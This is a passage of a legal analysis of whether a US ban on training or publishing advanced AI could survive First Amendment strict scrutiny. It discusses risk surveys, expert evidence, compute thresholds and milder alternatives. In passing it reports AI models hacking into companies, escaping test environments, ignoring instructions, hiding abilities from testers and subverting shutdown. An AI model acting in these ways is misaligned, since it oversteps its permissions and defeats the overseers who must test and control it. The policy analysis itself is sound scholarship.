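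*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median risk estimate of 10%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from what people had written about the risk, so their estimates are not a neutral second opinion, and they may be similar only because the models were trained on the same texts. Human researchers' answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%.

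A judge would also have to decide how large a risk the government must prove, which could settle the case. Half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 5% or less. If the law required a 5% risk, a judge who simply counted responses would find the experts almost evenly split, and the government would lose because it bears the burden of proof under strict scrutiny. A 10% threshold would be even harder for the government to meet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the same survey to show that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which means that most did not. If the court required only a risk clearly above zero, the count would probably favor the government.

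### Experts who reject the risk

The challengers would also have well-qualified witnesses. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He thought language models lacked abilities that even a cat has, such as planning and lasting memory. A government lawyer would cross-examine him on how much of that is still true, now that models complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

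An argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor has held up better because it does not depend on what models can do. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability estimate. An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves forecasters' personal judgment, and nobody can check how well they predict events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates.

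This is a strong objection to any particular estimate but a weaker reason to think the risk is small, because someone who cannot tell whether the chance is 10% or 0.1% cannot rule out 10%. That ignorance might be a good reason for caution in ordinary politics, but under strict scrutiny it helps the challengers, who do not have to prove that AI is safe.

They would add that nobody has observed any path from an AI system to human extinction. Supporters of a ban have described possible paths, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that gains control of weapons and factories. These paths are not evidence that the events will happen, even if a judge may find them plausible. The government could test parts of them, for instance by measuring whether a model can help design a pathogen or copy itself to another computer, but it could not test whether people would fail to stop the pandemic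 or the AI system.

### Kogan's argument that the risk is too speculative

The legal scholar Kogan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*, makes the most direct case against relying on extinction in court. He starts from the 2023 statement in which hundreds of public figures warned of the risk, then argues that the outputs of sophisticated AI systems are protected speech in many important cases, so restrictions on them must satisfy the First Amendment. He thinks these systems are unlikely to present enough risk to justify overriding it, which makes regulators' concern about extinction "minimally actionable". He sees this as a benefit because it protects useful technology from unnecessary rules about speculative dangers.

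Salib rejects the premise that AI outputs are protected speech, but the harder question here is whether Kogan is right about the risk. Kogan's article appeared in March 2025, more than a year before the break-ins and before Hubinger's warning, so the government could now offer evidence that he could not have considered. That evidence makes it harder to call every danger from AI speculative. It gives much less support to the claim that AI will kill everyone, so Kogan may still be right about extinction even if he is too optimistic about AI in general.

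Kogan's argument also fits some laws better than others. If a model's answers could help an amateur make a pathogen, the speech would contribute to the harm, and Kogan would be right to ask whether the risk justifies restricting protected outputs. But people who fear losing control of AI mainly worry about what a system would do, such as copying itself or breaking into a power grid. A law aimed at that danger might reduce protected outputs only as a side effect. The government would still have to prove its case, but a judge might be less suspicious of its motives.

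Mark and Scher are more hopeful about what the government could prove, especially about biological weapons, as their reading of *Holder* suggests. They still expect that a court applying strict scrutiny might be skeptical of speculative AI risks. They are more confident about intermediate scrutiny, because courts applying it have accepted interests such as highway safety and energy conservation, and an AI catastrophe would be far worse than traffic accidents or wasted energy.

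Mark and Scher also concede that they find no clear precedent for a prior restraint on publication based on a speculative risk, even an existential one, although they think the spread of superintelligence could be as dangerous as the spread of nuclear weapons. When the government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb, it had direct evidence of what such a bomb could do. In September 2025, they observed that there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's destructiveness, and warned that there might not be one before a court had to rule. The 2026 incidents have changed that only slightly, because a malicious software package does real harm but is not comparable to a hydrogen bomb explosion.

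Kogan disagrees with Mark and Scher about extinction less than their conclusions suggest. They all recognize that the main weakness in the government's case is its reliance on speculation. Mark and Scher think the government can overcome this for some dangers by starting with the most concrete ones, while Kogan thinks the First Amendment should usually prevail.

### How a judge would choose between experts

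A trial judge would first decide which experts could testify. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges ask whether an expert's method is reliable. They consider whether anyone can test it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it. A personal estimate of the chance of extinction does badly on nearly all of these factors, and nobody knows its error rate because human extinction has never happened.

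In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. The experts had relied partly on studies of infant mice to conclude that chemicals caused an electrician's lung cancer. A witness who inferred a 50% chance of human extinction from the results of an AI hacking test would risk having her opinion excluded for the same reason. Her testimony would be more likely to be admitted if she described what the models did in the test, explained what a more capable model could do in the same position, and left out the percentage.

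The rule applies to both sides, and an expert who testified that the risk was zero would have no better method than those who warn of it. Judges are also less strict about expert evidence when there is no jury to mislead, and a suit to block a ban would have no jury. A judge might therefore hear the experts on both sides and decide how much weight to give each opinion.

If respectable experts still disagreed, the outcome would depend on the level of scrutiny. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion although doctors disagreed about whether the method was ever necessary for a woman's health. The Court said legislatures have wide discretion where there is medical and scientific uncertainty, but it was not applying strict scrutiny. When it did apply strict scrutiny, in *Brown*, the disagreement counted against the state.

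A judge could decide how much expert disagreement weakens the government's case by asking what the experts disagree about. If both sides accepted that models can break into computers and sometimes ignore their instructions, and disagreed only about how dangerous later models would be, the government would have proved a good deal. It would have proved much less if they also disagreed about whether the tests were valid.

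Appeals courts usually accept a trial judge's factual findings unless those findings are clearly wrong, but they review the record more independently in First Amendment cases. Supreme Court justices, who have no background in machine learning, could therefore end up deciding which AI researchers to believe.

### What findings by Congress would add

To show a compelling interest, it would be unwise for Congress to rely only on a statutory finding that advanced AI threatens human survival. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), Virginia had prosecuted a newspaper's publisher for printing an accurate story about a confidential investigation of a judge. The state relied on its legislature's declaration that such stories were a clear and present danger to the courts. The Supreme Court replied that when a law restricts speech, judges must examine the danger for themselves, whatever the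 legislature has declared. Otherwise, a legislature could make any speech punishable by declaring it dangerous.

The weight of a congressional finding also depends on the evidence behind it. In *Carhart*, Congress had wrongly declared that no medical school taught the abortion method it was banning. The Court still upheld the law, but refused to defer uncritically to Congress. A similar error could do more damage under strict scrutiny. If Congress declared that scientists agreed about extinction, challengers could disprove it with a single survey.

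Too little evidence can hurt the government's case as much as false evidence. *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned a federal law that restricted sexual programs on cable television because the picture or sound sometimes leaked to homes that had not subscribed. The government had almost no evidence of how many children saw or heard them. The Court applied strict scrutiny, demanded "more than anecdote and supposition" and struck the law down. Extinction is a much graver harm than brief exposure to a sexual program, but testimony at a hearing from six worried scientists who each estimated its probability would still look a lot like supposition.

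Congress would do better to collect evidence and explain its inferences. Besides requiring test results from developers, it could hear both skeptics and supporters and say which steps toward extinction it considered proven and which it was predicting. A finding that nobody knows the probability, but that several independent lines of evidence point to a serious risk, would be easier to defend than a confident one. It would at least make the law's purpose clear, which matters because courts applying strict scrutiny look for the government's real reason and distrust one that its lawyers think of later.

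The D.C. Circuit did not require congressional findings in the TikTok case, but in cases about race the Supreme Court has required a legislature to have strong evidence before it acts. A court that applied that rule here would give less weight to incidents that happened after Congress passed a ban. Swenson reports that Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress in November 2026. They could hold hearings on the evidence long before they had the votes for a ban.

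Even a good record may not produce agreement, since a court would hear the same facts argued both ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes such a split over Anthropic's 2026 decision not to release its Mythos model widely. Some forecasters took the decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while others thought it showed that voluntary restraint could replace regulation.

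### A government that also promotes AI

The challengers would ask why a government that believed AI could kill everyone had been urging companies to build it faster. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears China will gain an advantage. Swenson adds that Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he has expressed openness to more guardrails.

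The government has lost speech cases before because its policies were inconsistent. In *Greater New Orleans Broadcasting Association v. United States* (1999), it defended a ban on broadcast advertisements for private casinos by citing the social costs of gambling. But federal law let casinos run by Native American tribes advertise, and federal policy encouraged tribal gambling. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied in states where gambling was legal, even though the test it used was easier for the government to meet than strict scrutiny. In several strict scrutiny cases, the Court has also said that a law does not protect an interest "of the highest order" if it leaves appreciable damage to that interest unprohibited.

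The government could more easily justify having promoted AI development in the past than continuing to promote it. An administration that had favored rapid development until models began breaking into real companies' computer systems would have a good explanation for changing its mind. The challengers would have a much stronger argument if the law banned training large models while another federal program paid for the data centers to train them.

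A president who wanted to win an AI race could argue that losing to China would also threaten national security, and judges usually defer to presidents on such questions. That argument would help those challenging a ban, because it implies that the United States is safer with advanced AI than without it. If Congress passed a ban over the president's veto, the court would have conflicting predictions from Congress and the president and could not defer to both.

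The president might then refuse to defend the law. In 2011 the Obama administration stopped defending a federal statute that denied recognition to same-sex marriages, and the House of Representatives hired its own lawyers to defend it. The House's lawyers could also defend an AI ban, but they would not have intelligence officials to swear that the danger was real. The courts relied heavily on evidence from such officials in *Holder* and the TikTok cases.

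Public opinion would not supply the missing evidence. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and that about eight in ten consider it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Congress might act on those numbers, but they are very weak proof of an actual problem, because courts enforce the First Amendment partly to protect speech that most people want to suppress.

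### What the Public Citizen lawsuit could put on record

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and names five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The complaint quotes warnings by the companies' own executives. As of mid-November, no company had filed a response and no judge had ruled.

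The lawsuit could produce evidence, although its allegations are not evidence themselves. If it survives the companies' first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives and researchers under oath. They might learn how often models have escaped their test environments, what safety staff told management and what probability of disaster the companies use in their planning. Congress could cite whatever became public, as could government lawyers defending a later ban.

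The companies' formal answers could be just as useful. A company that denied in court that its models could threaten humanity would have to explain why its chief executive had said otherwise. If it admitted the danger, the government could quote the admission in a later case. Their lawyers will probably avoid doing either by arguing that the warnings were opinions about future systems and that the law doesn't apply to them anyway.

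The case may never get that far. California lets a private plaintiff sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023, however, that an organization can qualify by spending its own resources to counter the unlawful practice. The companies might also invoke a California statute that allows early dismissal of lawsuits aimed at protected speech. Filing such a motion usually halts the exchange of evidence. The statute has an exception for some suits brought solely in the public interest, which the nonprofits would surely claim. Even if the nonprofits obtained the documents, the companies could ask the judge to seal trade secrets and security details.

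The plaintiffs emphasize the more concrete dangers. The headline of their announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction, although the complaint refers to products "that could kill us all". If the trial focuses on hacking and pathogens, it could produce excellent evidence for safety rules but little about whether AI will cause human extinction.

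The lawsuit could also bring the constitutional question before a court before Congress passes any ban. A court order forbidding a company to develop new models would be state action, even though private groups had asked for it. If AI development involves protected speech, the companies can raise the First Amendment as a defense, and a California judge might then have to decide whether the evidence of extinction risk is strong enough to show a compelling interest.

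## Whether a ban on training advanced AI could be narrowly tailored

Even if the government convinces a judge that advanced AI poses a real risk of human extinction, it could still lose on narrow tailoring. The judge would examine each clause of the training ban to see how much harmless work it forbids and how much dangerous work it misses, and would ask whether a milder law would protect people as well. In Winkler's census, most of the campaign speech laws that were struck down failed at this stage.

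### Harmless models above the line

A compute threshold doesn't measure what a model does. The threshold is 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and 10²⁵ in the Sanders and Casar pause. The 2025 Senate testing bill and California's transparency law, SB 53, both use 10²⁶, though neither forbids training. The table shows where four models fall. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B come from MIRI's draft, and the developers published the other two.

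| Model | Use | Training operations | Above 10²⁴ | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 (2024) | Designing proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | General | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | General | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | General | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |

Llama 3.1 is the most awkward of these for the government. Meta put its weights online in July 2024, and no catastrophe followed. Yet training an equivalent model today would use almost four times as much computation as the Sanders and Casar pause allows. Such a model would add almost nothing to the danger, because anyone can already download Llama 3.1. A company challenging the pause would probably build its case around an example like this.

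MIRI's threshold is lower and covers many more models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. The treaty's exception for medical technology might apply to a protein model like ESM3.

A court would also consider how much speech the ban prevents. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* discusses a cap on model size as a thought experiment. Supporters would call the cap's effect on artists incidental because it limits computation. But the models people most want to limit produce text, images and music, so artists could answer that less expression is one of the cap's main effects. Artists would keep every existing model and lose only what larger models might have helped them make, which no witness could describe in much detail.

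The government could reply that any threshold will cover some harmless cases, and cite *Williams-Yulee*, in which Chief Justice Roberts accepted imperfect tailoring. It could also defend a low threshold as a safety margin. But engineers can choose a safety margin for a bridge because they know roughly what load would break it. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, so the government would struggle to show that its margin is the right size.

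### Dangerous systems below the line

A threshold also misses some dangerous systems, and more each year because developers find more efficient methods. MIRI relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years. The Sanders and Casar pause would forbid that model now but allow it in 2029.

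Congress could lower the threshold by a factor of three each year to keep up with efficiency gains. After a little more than six years, the threshold would have fallen from 10²⁵ operations to 10²². According to MIRI, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week. A law aimed at a handful of giant companies would by then cover university laboratories and small businesses, so fixing the underinclusiveness would make the law more overinclusive. The efficiency gains are also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

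A limit on training also does not cover the computation used to run a model afterwards. A developer can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or by running many copies at once. It could train a model just under the limit and then use ten times as much computation to run it. MIRI's draft restricts further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, but it does not restrict prompting or other methods that leave the weights unchanged. MIRI sees the growing use of such methods as an early sign that controlling large training runs may become less effective.

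These gaps would not make a judge suspicious of Congress's motives, since they favor nobody in particular, but an exemption for the military would, for the reasons the worship cases suggest. Congress could create such an exemption by accident if the ban did not expressly cover the Pentagon. The summary by Sanders and Casar says that no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019).

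### Defining the system by computation, capability or outcome

Congress could avoid some of these problems by defining the forbidden system by its abilities or by the harm it could do. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The second definition in the Sanders and Casar bill is similar. In theory, such a definition fits the danger perfectly because it covers no harmless system.

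In practice, an engineer could not tell in advance whether a system could destroy humanity, and a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it could. The law might never produce a conviction, yet the threat of 20 years in prison could still deter a good deal of safe research. MIRI deals with this by assuming that any unauthorized training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. An American criminal court could not do the same if intent were part of the crime, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not give instructions that jurors could understand as requiring them to presume intent.

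The bill's other definition is based on capability and compares a system's cognitive performance with that of humans. Capability is a better guide to danger than computation, and a limit based on it remains just as useful when algorithms become more efficient. But developers discover most of a model's abilities only after training it, and a company needs to know before a training run starts whether the run is legal. It can reliably determine that only with a compute threshold. MIRI would prefer a capability limit but uses computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

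A law could combine a compute threshold with tests of a model's abilities. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to test its model at intervals during training and stop if the model showed a listed ability, such as copying itself to other computers. Training could continue for a harmless model like Llama 3.1. But the law would work only if the tests worked and dangerous abilities appeared gradually enough for someone to notice.

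The Sanders and Casar summary comes close to this idea and could hurt the government in court. It says the new AI agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Challengers would ask why Congress needed to ban a whole system if officials could have its dangerous capabilities removed.

### A ban by one country

The Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) is the best guide to how a court treats a danger that also comes from abroad. The Child Online Protection Act made it a crime to post commercial material harmful to minors on the web, though a site could defend itself by showing that it checked visitors' ages. One witness estimated that 40% of such material came from other countries, and the Court added that American sites could move overseas. Filtering software on a family's computer could block the material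 wherever it came from. The Court voted five to four to keep the law suspended.

A US training ban has the same gap. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. American developers might also move abroad.

However, most alternatives to a ban share this weakness. A US licensing or testing law would not bind Chinese developers either, so foreign competition does not make those laws better than a ban. The closer counterpart of filtering software is a defense that works no matter who builds the AI, such as securing computer networks or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The government would have to prove that such defenses would be less effective than a ban. MIRI argues that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than defending against them, and that even a defense that eventually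 works may come too late. That is plausible for pathogens. For a superintelligent system, the argument implies that people cannot reliably defend themselves against something much smarter than they are. That is also plausible, but nobody has been able to test it.

It is less clear whether a six-month delay would serve the government's interest. If someone will build a system that kills everyone despite the ban, the ban would still give eight billion people another six months of life and researchers another six months to make AI safer. A judge could reasonably call that a benefit. But the challengers would say that the ban made the disaster more likely by giving less careful developers the lead, and the government would have to disprove that. Export controls on chips might lengthen the delay. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to pursue such controls, along with international agreements.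 A court would probably accept a unilateral ban more readily as a short measure to allow time for negotiations than as a permanent law.

A treaty would improve the ban's fit more than any change to its wording. If China accepted the same limits, American companies could no longer argue that their nearest rival would overtake them. MIRI thinks an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

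Inspectors would still have to detect violations of the treaty. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international agreements. They expect that inspectors could monitor known chips and track new ones, but that hidden data centers will become impossible to find reliably as dangerous training needs less computation. Satellites reliably spot facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At the speeds MIRI assumes, that many chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. A satellite might well miss 1,000 chips, which could do it in about four months. Using public sources and looking only for large facilities, the research group Epoch AI has identified data centers holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though intelligence agencies would presumably find more.

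A court probably would not strike down a statute just because another country might cheat on a treaty. But the government could not claim that a treaty would prevent all prohibited training abroad. If it lowered the compute threshold to account for better algorithms, cheating would become easier to hide.

### How much the government must prove about an alternative

In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the government lost partly because it could not show that a milder law had failed. Most cable operators complied with the restriction on sexual channels by showing them only at night. The milder law, another section of the same act, let any household ask its cable company to block a channel completely for free. The government pointed out that fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked.

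The trial court saw three possible explanations: blocking might not work, cable companies might not have publicized it enough, or parents might not be very worried. The law could survive only if the government proved the first, but the evidence fitted the other two at least as well. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a five-justice majority that in such a case "the tie goes to free expression". He also required the government to prove that a better-advertised version of the blocking rule, which did not yet exist, would be ineffective. An AI company could therefore propose a testing system that nobody has built, and if the proposal was plausible, the government would have to prove that the system would not work.

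In *Ashcroft*, the justices added that the government must do more than show that an alternative has flaws. Filters blocked some harmless pages and missed some harmful ones, but the government still had to prove that they were less effective than the criminal law. A commission that Congress had created in the same act had scored filters higher than age checks. A favorable report on safety testing from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could weaken the government's case for a ban in the same way.

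The Court was also concerned that the trial judge's findings about the internet were five years old, and it wanted both sides to update them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* likewise ties the ruling to the age-checking technology of the time. Evidence about what AI models can do goes out of date much faster.

In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny but still struck down a Massachusetts law that made it a crime, with a few exceptions, to stand within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic. The state said it had tried other approaches, but it could not name a single prosecution under its existing laws in at least 17 years. Its evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a government must show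 that milder measures would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier". Strict scrutiny would require at least that much, so Congress would struggle to argue that mandatory testing had failed if nobody had ever enforced it.

One distinction in *McCullen* helps the government. Roberts explained that Tennessee could keep campaigners away from polling places in *Burson* because voter intimidation and election fraud are hard to detect, whereas anyone can see a crowd blocking a doorway. Abilities that a model hides from its testers are also hard to detect, which makes them much more like election fraud than like a blocked doorway.

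*Paxton* may have made a ban harder for the government to defend. In *Playboy*, Kennedy wrote that content-based burdens on speech must pass the same test as content-based bans. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a critical account of the 2025 ruling, reads it as allowing a different level of scrutiny for each. If courts apply that idea to AI, a licensing or testing law might need to pass only intermediate scrutiny. It would then be clearer that Congress could pass such a law, and the government would find it harder to explain why it chose a ban.

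### Six milder laws

Transparency laws are the least restrictive alternative, and two states have already enacted them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports. To rule out this alternative, the government would have to prove that knowing about a danger does not prevent it. It should be able to do so fairly easily, since a company can publish its plan, report an incident and carry on training. For example, SB 53 was already in force when ChatGPT hacked into another AI company in July. Still, the reports could give Congress much of the evidence it needs about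 the other alternatives.

Liability would let companies train what they like but make them pay for the damage. The government would have to show that the threat of lawsuits would not make developers careful enough. For extinction, this is almost true by definition, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Even a disaster that killed a million people could cost more than any company is worth, which is the most a company can lose. The R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* argues for a related approach, punishing fraud, extortion and other criminal misuse directly. That works for crimes committed by people the police can arrest afterwards.

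Security rules are a more serious alternative. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing from nuclear power, where reactors must have accident prevention features. For AI, these would include air-gapping, or keeping a model's computers disconnected from outside networks. The government would have to prove that thieves could still reach the model or that it could still escape. The misconfigured tests in which Claude models reached the internet would be good evidence that isolation can fail by mistake. A company would answer that such mistakes justify inspections rather than a ban.

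Whether mandatory testing would be enough depends largely on when the danger begins. Testing a finished model is soon enough if the model becomes dangerous only when the public can use it. If the model could cause harm while its developers were still training or testing it, the government could argue that the test comes too late. The government would also rely on evidence that models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. Both arguments are stronger for future systems than for present ones.

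Congress could instead let companies train powerful models but forbid their release or sale. To defend a training ban against this alternative, the government would have to show that a model is dangerous even inside the company, for instance because employees use it to write code and do research. MIRI makes the better argument that once a dangerous model exists, officials have to control every computer that might run it as well as every computer that might train another. That could require far more surveillance than a limit on training, so the ban might be less intrusive. This argument assumes that somebody would steal or leak the weights, which the companies would dispute.

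Licensing is the hardest alternative for the government to dismiss, because an agency can refuse a license. Mark and Scher compare their licensing system, called approval regulation, to the staged approval of new drugs and to nuclear regulation, which requires a company to get permission to build a reactor and then a license to run it.

To prove that licensing would fail, the government would need to show that officials could not tell a safe application from a dangerous one. MIRI believes that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make very advanced AI share human values. If so, a competent agency would refuse every application to build superintelligence, and licensing would have the same effect as a ban until somebody solved the problem. A ban's only advantage would be that it protects people from an incompetent or compliant agency. The challengers would reply that Congress should create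 a better agency instead.

The Sanders and Casar bill makes this harder to answer, because it would license advanced AI and permanently ban only superintelligence. The government would have to explain why it trusts a department to judge one kind of system but not the other. Its best explanation would be that people could recover from a mistake about advanced AI but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence.

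### When the first failure could be the last

In *McCullen*, Chief Justice Roberts faulted Massachusetts for not seriously trying milder tools. The state could have tried them at little risk, because failure would have meant more crowding outside a clinic on Saturday mornings. If licensing failed to stop an AI system that killed everyone, Congress could not then try a ban. This is the best argument for a training ban, and *Playboy*, *Ashcroft* and *McCullen* do not refute it, because all three concerned harms that a legislature could observe, measure and correct.

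Mark and Scher point out that governments usually regulate after a disaster. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and it passed major financial reforms only after the 2008 crisis pushed unemployment to 10%. MIRI adds that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a plan to stop later may mean stopping too late. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the Sanders and Casar bill, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

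The challengers would reply that this argument excuses the government from proving that a ban is necessary. An official could rule out every milder law just by describing a disaster as irreversible. The same reasoning could have justified closing the Large Hadron Collider. It would also reverse the rule in *Playboy*, because the government would win when the evidence was evenly balanced, as long as the harm it feared was bad enough. A ban can do permanent harm too, since repealing it would not help a patient who had already died waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered.

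The reply is right about the burden of proof, but it does not show that the government must wait for a catastrophe. Officials can test an alternative without risking human extinction. They could run a licensing system for today's models, whose failures are survivable, and count how often an approved model does something its developer had ruled out. They could also hire experts to break into secure laboratories, or plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether inspectors find it. If inspectors regularly missed flaws in weak models, a judge would have good reason to think they would miss worse ones in stronger models. If inspectors found nearly all the flaws, the government would have to explain why that success would not last. It might be able to, since a more capable model could be better at hiding its flaws. Either way, the government would be offering evidence about the alternative, as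 *Playboy* requires.

The argument also covers only systems whose failure would be irreversible. It is convincing for a superintelligence that could overpower humanity but weak for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, because people have lived with Llama 3.1 for more than two years. A judge could therefore accept it as a defense of the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill and reject it as a defense of the pause. That would hurt the government, because the permanent ban relies on an unworkable definition, while the pause sets a numerical limit that companies can follow.

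### A version with a better chance

A bill written with these cases in mind would be narrower than any of the current proposals. It might have six main provisions:

- The law would forbid training a general-purpose model with more computation than any model that the public had already used for a year. Congress would write the number into the statute, and any later training of the same model would count toward the total.
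- Anyone could train a larger model for a single safe purpose, such as reading X-rays or forecasting the weather, and anyone could go on using existing models. Federal agencies, including the Pentagon, would have to obey the same limit as companies.
- A developer could exceed the limit if it showed that its training run met a published safety standard. It could quickly appeal a refusal to a court.
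- The law would expire after two years unless Congress voted to renew it.
- Every six months, officials would publish findings on what the newest models could do, which milder measures the government had tried, how those measures had performed, and whether other countries were accepting similar limits.
- Courts would enforce the limit mainly through fines and injunctions, and only people who knowingly broke it could go to prison.

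This threshold would allow a new Llama 3.1 and every other model that has been in public use for at least a year. The exception for developers who can prove safety would answer much of the argument for licensing, because the law would forbid only training that nobody could show to be safe. The findings would give the government the record that Massachusetts lacked in *McCullen* and keep it more current than the one in *Ashcroft*. The lighter penalties would also help. Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority in *Ashcroft*, considered six months in prison "strong medicine", and the Sanders and Casar bill allows 20 years.

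People who share MIRI's view would think this threshold far too high, because it would let companies keep building models as large as the biggest ones already in public use. They would have a point, and it leads to the draft's main weakness, which is that the law limits computation while AI also improves through better algorithms. The law expires after two years, about the time it would take efficiency gains to make the threshold ten times too loose. A sudden discovery could do so much sooner.

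MIRI says that AI could still advance through better algorithms if only computation were limited, and vice versa, so its proposed treaty would also restrict research. The challengers would quote this to show that even the ban's supporters do not expect a limit on training to work for long by itself. Congress could respond by restricting research too, but it would then have to defend a law against sharing scientific ideas.

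## Whether a ban on publishing AI research or model weights could be justified

A publication ban would slow the spread of better algorithms, which make a compute threshold less effective. But it would probably stop researchers before they publish, and courts are more hostile to such prior restraints than to almost any other restriction on speech.

### *Near* and the Pentagon Papers

In 1927 Jay Near's newspaper, the *Saturday Press*, accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters, in articles full of antisemitic abuse. According to the *Near v. Minnesota* entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, the police chief stopped vendors from selling the paper, saying it was inciting a riot. The county attorney then shut it down under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. Near could safely resume publishing only if he convinced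 a judge that the new issues were acceptable.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent censorship before publication, even if the law could punish a publisher afterwards. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships or the number and location of troops. Publishing either would endanger particular people within days, and the enemy would need little more than the newspaper to find them.

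Forty years later, the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), known as the Pentagon Papers case. In an unsigned opinion of three paragraphs, the Court said that there is a heavy presumption against any prior restraint and that the government had not justified this one. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions.

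The test that lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart believed that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher cite this test to the unsigned opinion, but it does not appear there.

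Only two justices, Stewart and White, endorsed this test, but a government that failed it would have lost the case, because three others would also have voted against it, making a majority of five. Justices Hugo Black and William O. Douglas thought the First Amendment left no room for such orders against the press. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troop ship already at sea.

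Two parts of the case would help a government defending an AI ban. Brennan was willing to suppose that, even in peacetime, the government might suppress information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust". Several justices also objected that Congress had never authorized the order. White said the government had failed to justify it, "at least in the absence of" a suitably limited statute, and Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that Congress had twice refused to give the president this power. A publication ban passed by Congress would avoid that objection, though the government would still need evidence of the harm.

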